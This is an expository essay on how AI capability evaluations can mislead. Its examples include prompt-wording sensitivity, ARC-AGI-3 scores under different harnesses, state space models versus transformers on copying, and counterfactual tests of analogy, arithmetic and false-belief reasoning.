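Suppose a system scores 40% under four wordings of a prompt and 90% under the others. The low scores don't show that the system is incapable, because it does well under other wordings, but they do count against its reliability. If 70% of users phrased their requests in the four low-scoring ways, average accuracy across all users would be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%.

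A tester who claims that one system is worse than another has to treat both alike, and using the same prompt for both may not be enough. Hua and colleagues describe earlier work in which no prompt format was consistently best across models, and a case in which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models. A fairer comparison would average each system's scores over the same varied prompts, or put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each.

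The example also shows how strongly one failure should count as evidence. Suppose capable systems typically behave like this one, while incapable systems fail 95% of items under any wording. If a tester picks one of the ten prompts at random, a capable system fails an item 30% of the time. A failure is therefore about 3.2 times as likely from an incapable system (0.95 / 0.30), and this likelihood ratio moves even odds to a 76% belief that the ability is missing. If the tester knows that the prompt is one of the good six, the ratio is 9.5 and the belief rises to 90%, but if it is one of the bad four, the ratio is 1.6 and the belief is only 61%. All items under the same prompt share its flaws, so testing a few different wordings can be more informative than adding items.

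### Why the best score needs fresh items

The highest of many scores is partly luck. If six prompts each have a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone gives each score on a 100-item test a standard deviation of about three points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the six scores will average about 94%. Taking the highest score raises the result far more for a system that can only guess. On 20 questions with four options each, such a system will average five right answers, but if someone tries 100 prompts and each produces new guesses, the best score will be about ten.

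The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. On 20 new questions, the guesser's winning prompt should get about five right again. The lowest of many scores needs the same check, because bad luck makes the worst prompt look worse than it is. Finding out whether a prompt supplies the ability, for instance by spelling out the method, requires a different check, which is to give the same prompt to a system believed to lack the ability.

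Faghih and colleagues report a more generous measure than best-prompt accuracy. It counts a question as correct if the model gets it right under at least one wording, which can differ from question to question. With four options and ten wordings, a model guessing at random each time would succeed on 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, of the questions. Faghih and colleagues asked for free answers, which are much harder to guess, but an occasional lucky answer still counts as knowledge. Their strict measure, which requires a correct answer under every wording, can instead understate what a model knows, because one slip or one bad paraphrase makes the whole question count as wrong.

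### Building wording into the estimate

Most benchmarks report accuracy under a single prompt and treat it as a measurement of ability. In *Position*, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue that this relies on an unstated theory of capability, an account of how ability produces scores. In classical test theory, the simplest such account, a score is the true score plus random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson add a term for wording:

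φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The observed score φᵢ on question i combines the system's underlying score θᵢ, the shift s(xᵢ) caused by the wording xᵢ, and random error εᵢ. We cannot separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ) using a single score. A result of 40% could come from an underlying score of 70% and a wording that lowers it by 30 points, or from an underlying score of 40% and a neutral wording.

Jo and Wilson separate θ from the shifts by assuming that the shifts average zero over the natural ways of phrasing a question. In the example with ten prompts, θ is then 70%, and the shifts are +20 points for six prompts and −30 for four, which sum to zero. An ordinary benchmark can't support this estimate because it has only one wording per question. The same people also usually write all the questions in a similar style, so the shifts may all go the same way.

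Jo and Wilson therefore use several wordings of each question and estimate the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws questions at random from the test, keeping all wordings of a question together, and records how much the average varies. The wordings are kept together because ten wordings of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. If the system averages 70% and wording makes no difference, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points, but treating the answers as independent would give only 3.

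The weak point is the word "natural", because nobody knows the true distribution of phrasings and generated paraphrases only approximate it. If users only ever chose the six good prompts, the same system would have a θ of 90%. The estimated ability thus depends partly on whose phrasings the evaluator counts, and Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state that choice on an "Evaluation Card", along with everything they averaged over or held fixed. They consider the objection that developers need quick, simple scores more than careful inference. They reply that even a quick score involves assumptions about what counts as noise, and that developers can state those assumptions without working more slowly.

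### Noise or deficit

People who regard sensitivity to prompts as noise can point out that a benchmark's wording depends on who happened to write it, and that knowing whether a clause is a promise not to sue has nothing to do with the examples before the question. A company that sorts contracts can also find a good prompt, check it on new clauses and use it every time. For that company, GPT-5.4's 92.9% is a better guide to what the system can do than its 53.9%, which is a reason to change the prompt.

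Members of the public who type questions into a chatbot don't know which wording works, and they often can't tell that an answer is wrong because they are asking about something they don't know. Faghih and colleagues argue that a reliable system should give the same answer to any two questions with the same meaning. On this view, averaging results across wordings hides inconsistency. A system that answers each wording correctly 70% of the time has the same average as one that always fails on 30% of wordings and always succeeds on the rest, but people who habitually use the failing wordings would get nothing useful from the second system.

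Whether sensitivity to wording is a deficit depends on the claim being made about the system, as it does with the reading load in a mathematics problem. A system can know chemistry and still fail to recognise a request in unfamiliar words, but that failure counts against a claim that it understands questions about chemistry.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may be uncertainty about the answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the wording, ten wordings will almost certainly produce a mix of right and wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues removed random sampling from their tests, but when two answers are almost equally probable, any small change to the input can still change which one the model gives. Evaluators could check for this by also running a single wording many times with sampling turned on. If the answers vary as much as they do across wordings,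 the variation probably comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer rather than from the phrasing.

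## Memory, tools and architecture

A tester who has found a fair wording still has to decide what the model remembers between steps and whether it can use tools, such as a calculator. When several systems take the same test, testers usually try to make these conditions equal. They can do this by giving every system the same interface or by giving each system the conditions it was built for. Similarly, a tester could treat two people equally in a reading test by having them share a pair of glasses or by letting each wear their own.

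The choice led to a public dispute in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games. One model scored at most 62.7% with a common interface and up to 99.9% with its developer's own way of managing memory.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of a language or culture would not help (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

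The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a fairly efficient first-time human player needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a cap for systems that beat the human baseline. Private reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that finishes only the first three, with twice the baseline number of actions each time, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 1/4 = 10%. A low score can therefore hide a good deal of success.

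The scores at release were too low for that to matter much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation contrasted these results with its finding that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure is the share of games that at least two out of ten players solved, not a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%. On that estimate, people were still far ahead, but their lead was about half the gap between 100% and 1%.

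### What the official harness discarded

The official harness gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. It worked in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the record of the game so far and the current grid, written out as text.
2. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply that ends with an action.
3. The harness plays the action and adds the reply and the new grid to the record, but discards the private reasoning.
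4. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A model could save a thought by writing it in its reply, and the instructions told it that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Any plan or suspicion it left out of the reply was gone by the next move.

The record's limit of 175,000 characters left room for at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell, because each grid has 4,096 cells. One level of a game called vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the start of that level could drop out of the record before the model reached the end. Later levels are also designed to build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the comparison with people was not species-fair in Firestone's sense.

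ARC Prize at first blamed the models' reasoning for their low scores. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, correctly noticed a mirror effect in one game but went on to consider whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 instead settled confidently on wrong theories. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory at all. But a player who forgot their reasoning after every move would also keep reopening questions they had already answered. The record of play fits both explanations, and the way to distinguish them is to change the harness.

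OpenAI did so in July 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation and turned on compaction, which summarizes old history instead of dropping it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from the beginning. OpenAI sells these settings and recommends them in the same article, so it had a reason to publicise the result. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both settings, and the company trains its models to work with them. Much of Sol's original failure therefore came from a memory loss that its ordinary users would not have encountered.

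Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished. The gain from the new settings should therefore be measured from 13.3%, not 7.8%, which makes the rise to 38.3% a factor of about three rather than five. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for a rival model from Anthropic. Those two scores come from different sets of games and different harnesses. It is hard to say which model these differences favour, because the foundation's technical report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

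### The case for a plain harness

The foundation had good reasons to keep its harness simple. A harness can contain its builders' intelligence, and a high score then partly measures the builders. In an extreme case, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A less obvious harness might tell the model to look for a character it can steer. The human testers got no such hint, and the foundation wanted to know how well a model handles a game that nobody has prepared it for. The foundation also used a common prompt and banned tools so that results from different companies would be comparable.

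The foundation also had some evidence. Before the release, researchers with access to only three of the public games built harnesses, which the foundation then tried on the rest. One harness, written by a team at Duke University, lets the model run Python code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that success with a purpose-built harness on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

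The two results don't quite support that conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had, so the harness carried over to at least one new game, though not to all of them. The 97.1% also affects how to interpret the 0% on the same game. The foundation itself infers from the 97.1% that the model could perceive the grid and use the interface. Unless the Python searches supplied the solution, the model could also work out the game once it had access to its own history.

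The zero on BP35 did not last either. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it averaged 98.98% on the 25 public games. Given that average and a maximum of 100% per game, it must have scored at least 74% on BP35. The improvement isn't due to the harness alone, because these models were also newer than Opus 4.6.

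Sol's results on the public games show how far a harness can move a single model:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Sol's 95.4% is slightly generous and may partly reflect luck, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which it scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Besides restoring the model's memory, Schema tells it to form a hypothesis, write it as code and test it. Whether a model would do this unprompted is a large part of what the games were designed to test. The score is therefore good evidence that Sol can carry out such a method, but weaker evidence that it would have come up with the method on its own.

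NVIDIA (2026) similarly reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the official result on the semi-private games, but the 100% probably comes from the public games, so AVO may not account for the whole difference.

### Where to draw the line

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed ARC-AGI-3, responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He accepted general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and were available to all of the developer's customers. This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction but not Schema.

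Chollet's rule is based on where a feature came from. Checking this is sensible, because a feature made for all ChatGPT users can't contain hints about the games, but it doesn't show whether the feature does the work that the test is meant to measure. Running Python code is also a general feature that many customers have, and the Duke harness relied on it, yet the foundation leaves tools off by default. The foundation can defend that choice if it wants to know what a model can work out without a computer's help, but it can't justify the choice by the rule.

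Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. A common interface doesn't guarantee equality either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation had connected to the models in an older way, without features that Anthropic's connection already offered. If it had, the shared interface matched the design of one company's models more closely than the other's.

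The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models. Chain of thought, for example, began as a technique that outside researchers applied to a model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. By July 2026 retained reasoning had already moved most of the way from harnesses into models. By then, a test without it was more a test of a model missing one of its usual parts than a test of the plain model.

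### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The foundation now tests models under both kinds of equality. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes a Standard harness, which is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory-management features, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. According to the policy, the two "answer different evaluation questions", and the foundation reports their results separately.

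OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the semi-private games under both in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs (rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars) at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
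| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Standard harness, more effort raised the score by 24 points and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish the games. With the adapter, more effort made almost no difference. The foundation runs each test only once, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may well be due to chance.

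*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's explanation of the July results doesn't fully account for this, because at that setting there should have been little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Perhaps the summaries of old history matter more than the preserved reasoning, or perhaps Astra reasons in its visible replies when it can't reason privately. Running the games with only one of the two settings turned on would help settle the question.

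Constantin's title goes too far, because the model mattered a lot too. Sol had the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3%, though that was on the public games. With the official interface, Astra's best score was eight times Sol's. But as Constantin points out, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which attributes the adapter's entire contribution to the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% as proof that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and doesn't name the harness in that sentence.

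The 99.9% score shows that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as a good human player, so a failure with the Standard harness can't show that it lacks this ability. The 62.7% score shows that Astra learns them much less efficiently when it has to decide for itself what to write down. This weakness matters to anyone who connects to the model through software that discards its reasoning, but not to someone who uses it in ChatGPT.

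For the claim that one system is worse than another, the choice of harness can change the size of the gap and perhaps the order. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points with the common interface, the Standard harness, and by 2.5 points when each model uses its developer's own adapter. Gemini may be much worse at choosing what to write down, or the Standard harness may suit it less. Both models score close to the maximum with their adapters, so we would need harder games to find out which is better at learning them. Until then, Claude's lead is good evidence about which model does best with a plain interface, but only suggestive evidence about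 which is best at the games.

### Training from scratch

Developers can change a harness in an afternoon, but they fix a network's architecture, the arrangement of its internal parts, before training begins. A failure that follows from the architecture therefore looks more serious. But to show that the architecture caused the failure, researchers have to train different designs under equal conditions, and here again "equal" has two meanings.

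Most language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, it can look back at every earlier token in its context window, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. In the simplest version, the state h and the output y at step t are

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ

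where xₜ is the new input and A, B and C are matrices that the model learns. Each step takes the same amount of work, however long the text is, which makes these models attractive for very long inputs.

Long Range Arena, a benchmark that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2020, seemed to show that state space models were also far better than transformers at using long inputs. Its sequences run from about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. In one task, a network reads a film review one character at a time and decides whether it is positive. In another, it receives a picture as a single line of pixels and decides whether a path connects two dots. Transformers averaged a little over 50% on the benchmark and did no better than guessing on the longest version of the path task. S4, a state space model that Gu, Goel and Ré published in 2021, averaged more than 80% and was the first model to succeed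 at that version.

In all of these comparisons, the networks started from random values and learned only from labelled examples. This gave every architecture the same conditions, but hardly anyone trains transformers that way. They normally go through pretraining first, where they learn to predict hidden or upcoming parts of their input. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added this step for both architectures without using outside data. The networks learned to fill in missing parts of the benchmark's own inputs before they learned the labels.

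After that, ordinary transformers matched S4's published results, and only small gaps remained between them and S4. State space models also improved, beating the best earlier result on an even longer version of the path task by 20 points. S4's designers had given it carefully chosen starting values that help it retain information over long distances. Amos and colleagues found that pretraining made these values mostly unnecessary, which suggests that the transformers had the capacity to connect distant parts of a sequence but lacked a good starting point.

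The original scores were still accurate for the way the researchers had trained the models. Someone planning to train a network from random values on a few thousand labelled sequences would have been right to choose S4. But the scores could not support a claim about what transformers can do in general, because that claim covers every reasonable way of training them.

### Copying a string

Some differences between the architectures don't disappear with better training. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) asked models to copy a string of symbols, and proved that a model with a fixed-size state must fail once the string is long enough.

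The proof works by counting. After reading the string, the model can use only its state to reproduce it. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵇ strings. If there are D possible symbols, there are Dⁿ strings of length n, and therefore

P(correct copy of a random string) ≤ 2ᵇ / Dⁿ

A model with a 1,000-bit state can hold exactly 200 symbols from an alphabet of 32, because each symbol carries 5 bits. It can copy at most one in 32 strings of 201 symbols, and at most about one in a million strings of 204. Rewording the instructions or adding training data can't change this limit.

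A transformer avoids the problem because it keeps a record of every token. Jelassi and colleagues proved that even a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few symbols occurred before and writing the symbol that followed them. In their experiments, transformers also learned to copy from fewer examples than the state space models and did better on strings longer than those in training.

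"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" also reports a large advantage for transformers among pretrained language models. One test gave the models a phone book and asked for a particular person's number. The state space models probably had room to store the phone book but had not learned to use it for exact recall, so the paper's proof that a fixed-size state limits copying probably doesn't explain their failures. A state of a million 16-bit numbers has 16 million bits, enough in principle for a million tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, and a phone book with a few hundred names is far shorter. Better training might improve the models' recall.

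The order of the prompt may matter too. A model given the name before the phone book only has to find one entry, whereas a model given it afterwards has to remember them all. Failing when the name comes last is evidence that a model can't recall a long text exactly, but not that it can't find a name in one. The comparison also depends on the task, as much as it did in Long Range Arena. Copying favors a memory that keeps everything, and a transformer needs more computation to maintain that memory as the text grows. Some developers now build hybrids that combine both kinds of layer.

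### Limits that go away and limits that stay

OpenAI removed Sol's memory loss by changing two settings, without changing the network. No setting can remove the copying limit, because a state of 1,000 bits cannot hold 1,020 bits of random symbols. A failure that better settings remove is weak evidence about the system people use, as long as they use those settings. If a failure remains under every setting available to users, it is strong evidence against relying on the system for that task, whatever the cause.

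To apply the test, a critic must say which system the claim is about. Long Range Arena's low scores counted against the particular networks that produced them, because nobody who received one of those networks could fix it by changing a setting, but they did not count against transformers as a design. Similarly, a company that uses Sol through older software without retained reasoning has a system that forgets its plans, even if a better setting exists. The low score is the relevant one for that company until it changes its software.

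Letter counting is a harder case because the cause is permanent and the failure is not. A language model that reads "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" will always read it that way, unless its developer retrains it with a different set of tokens. (The grids of ARC-AGI-3 don't raise this problem for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's software turns nearly every character of a grid into a token of its own.) If a permanent cause were enough, every miscount would count fully against the system. What the model has to do to get the right answer, however, depends on the conditions:

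| Condition | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| It answers at once | The number of r's in each token, and the ability to add them |
| It spells the word out first | The spelling of each token, and the ability to count |
| The user types the letters with spaces between them | The ability to count |
| It can run code | An accurate copy of the word, and a one-line program |

Putting spaces between a word's letters usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, its earlier mistake came from lacking the spelling or not using it. That result excuses the model if the test was about counting, but not if it was about spelling, because the user has supplied the spelling.

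Code removes the obstacle in a different way. The model writes the word into a program using the same tokens, but software converts them to text before the program runs, so the program receives every letter even though the model never did. Recent models can make good use of this kind of help, as they did on Koplow and colleagues' long formulas.

The remaining failures come from models that answer without help. Wrong answers are to be expected when a small open model has to give the count as its very next token, as in the test by Datta and colleagues. The known miscounts by the strongest models of late 2025 are too few to establish an error rate, and newer models may well do better. A tester could check by giving a current model a few hundred invented words and running each one with and without code. Correct answers in both conditions would show that the token boundaries no longer matter in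 practice. If the model succeeded only with code, that would be a good reason to leave code turned on, but its mistakes would be weak evidence that it can't count.

A chatbot may also be able to run code but answer from memory instead. If it then gives the wrong number, tokenization doesn't excuse the error, because the system had a reliable method and didn't use it. The failure is no evidence that the chatbot can't do the task, but it counts fully against a claim that the chatbot can be trusted with questions about spelling.

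## Altered versions of familiar problems

A system may solve a problem because it understands it, or because its training data contained something very similar. To find out which, researchers change a detail and test the system again. Rewording a question leaves the problem as it was, but these changes create a new problem that the same method should still solve. The reasoning behind such tests runs as follows:

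1. A system that understands a kind of problem can solve variants of it.
2. This system solves the original problem but fails the variant.
3. So it does not understand the problem, and it solved the original in some other way.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is too strong. Someone who understands multiplication can work out 12 × 4 in their head and still get 1,297 × 4,863 wrong. The argument also depends on the variant being no harder than the original for a solver who understands the problem. Wu and colleagues relied on this assumption in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), expecting a model with a general procedure to do about as well on altered tasks as on ordinary ones. They also found that models such as GPT-4 beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so understanding need not be all or nothing.

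An alteration can add an unrelated step that causes even solvers who understand the problem to fail. Failure is then only weak evidence that a system lacks understanding, as it is on a test that may be broken.

### Shuffled alphabets

A dispute over letter-string analogies centered on this assumption. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

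Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data. In *Response* (2023), they tested it with a made-up alphabet, and it did poorly. Lewis and Mitchell tested the idea more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. People averaged 75% and did about as well with strange alphabets as with the ordinary one. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-3.5 averaged 35% and GPT-4 averaged 45%, and their scores fell as the alphabets became less familiar. GPT-4 still seemed to understand the set-up, since it almost always gave the right answer when asked which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet.

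In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled alphabets had added a step. They argued that a solver has to find each letter's position in the list to see how two letters are related in an unfamiliar order. That takes counting, which language models were known to do badly.

If GPT-4 failed because it couldn't count, it should recover once it could count by running code. Code should help much less if GPT-4 couldn't reason by analogy, because it would still have to work out what to compute. In the published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. Without code, it scored 21.7%. When they told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5%,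 so the improvement came from the code. Reasoning in words helped a little but left GPT-4 well below people.

The 2024 version gives the results with code for each type of problem. GPT-4 solved 70 of 120:

| Type of problem | Solved, out of 20 | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Move the first letter back | 16 | 0 of 4 |
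| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Put swapped letters back in order | 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 | 16 of 20 |

All nine errors in extending a sequence came from the ten problems where the next letter was two places along. In those nine, GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the gap and wrongly took it to be one place. It used code in the tenth and got the answer right. Most of the answers behind the zero in the last row followed a rule that also explained the example, so the zero is less damning than it looks. For instance, swapping the second and fourth letters can give the same result as restoring alphabetical order.

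In a fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell object that people can see which letter follows b in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They add that the inventors of these puzzles meant to keep arithmetic out of them, whereas the code turns letters into familiar number patterns such as 5 6 7 8. Webb and colleagues answer that GPT-4 came up with this conversion itself, and that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms.

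GPT-4 could apply a relation in a shuffled alphabet when Lewis and Mitchell named it, as with "next letter", but it was right only 10.8% of the time when Webb and colleagues asked for the interval between two nearby letters. These findings are compatible because they concern different skills. An analogy requires both, since the solver has to recognise the step in the example before repeating it elsewhere. Whether recognising a step in a new alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy or an auxiliary demand depends on how one defines the ability. The experiment in which GPT-4 ran code can't settle that, but it does show that GPT-4 could find and transfer many of the rules once it had the letters' positions. Its failures without code are therefore good evidence that it was unreliable with new alphabets, but poor evidence of a general inability to reason by analogy.

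People's steady scores don't justify the assumption, because a step can be easy for people and hard for a model. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of steps along the alphabet but can look back at it as they work.

Counting doesn't explain every drop in accuracy either. Lewis and Mitchell also used three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver fills in a blank by working out the pattern. When they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was in all nine positions, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy. The prompt asked for only the answer, so GPT-4 couldn't write out its reasoning. It may also be easier for a language model to continue a pattern than to fill a gap in one, but that explanation needs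 to be tested separately.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared models with children aged seven to nine:

| Solver | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 could name the neighbours of a symbol about as well as those of a letter, so its drop in performance wasn't due to not knowing the symbols' order. But the models could write at most ten tokens, so they couldn't use chain of thought. When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule by itself, the models still struggled to step backwards or two places forwards through the symbols.

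Scoring an answer letter by letter, rather than as a whole string, can show where it went wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scored small models this way on problems using the ordinary alphabet. In problems where the first letter moves back one place, a Gemma model given two examples got that letter right only 23.6% of the time but always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

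Trouble with counting is less likely to explain failures by current models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of trials without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Finding positions in a list is a slightly different task, but if a current model reasoned at length and still failed the shuffled alphabets, counting probably wasn't the cause.

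### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the same argument to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than on a typical set of variants. In a second test, they added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy dropped by up to 65%. They suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

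The evidence from the new numbers is weak. All 25 models took the same 100 original problems, so 21 results in one direction are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and compared each problem with its own variants. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar, and after adjusting for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. Five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats.

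A drop can be real without being statistically significant, since a test of 100 problems can reliably detect only fairly large drops. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual error bars are also far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Where a drop is real, the original score may have been too high. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that some models had seen GSM8K problems in training. If so, the variants give a better estimate of what those models can do.

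The irrelevant sentences had a larger effect. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that they had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0% in Apple's original test. Apple didn't release those problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new irrelevant sentences for 945 problems. It then tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found drops in accuracy close to the original ones.

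Many of the sentences were not clearly irrelevant, however. One problem gave a price and added that the items had been on sale for €12 each the month before, which leaves some doubt about which price applies. A reader may reasonably assume that a fact in a school mathematics problem is there to be used. GPT-5.5 reviewed the sentences and judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On those problems, no model's accuracy fell by more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Improvements in models can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o was one of the three models.

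The filter may remove genuine failures along with unfair items, because a model may call a sentence ambiguous for the same reason that the sentence misleads other models. The replication used a second AI reviewer, which kept 36% of the sentences, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drop disappeared with either selection. It would be better to show the sentences to people and see which ones change their answers.

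### Stories about false beliefs

The same issue arose in tests of whether models understand what other people believe. In a standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen inside the bag, reads the label, and the test-taker has to say what Sam thinks the bag contains. Early in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 answered most such questions correctly. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, for example, the model still answered that Sam expected chocolate.

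Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. This is reasonable if the claim is that a model understands beliefs in general, because a clear counterexample counts heavily against a general claim. The failures are weaker evidence that the model has no such understanding, since a few striking stories show that errors occur but not how often. The stories may also be less clear than they look, because mentioning that Sam reads the label suggests that the label matters, even though she can see the popcorn.

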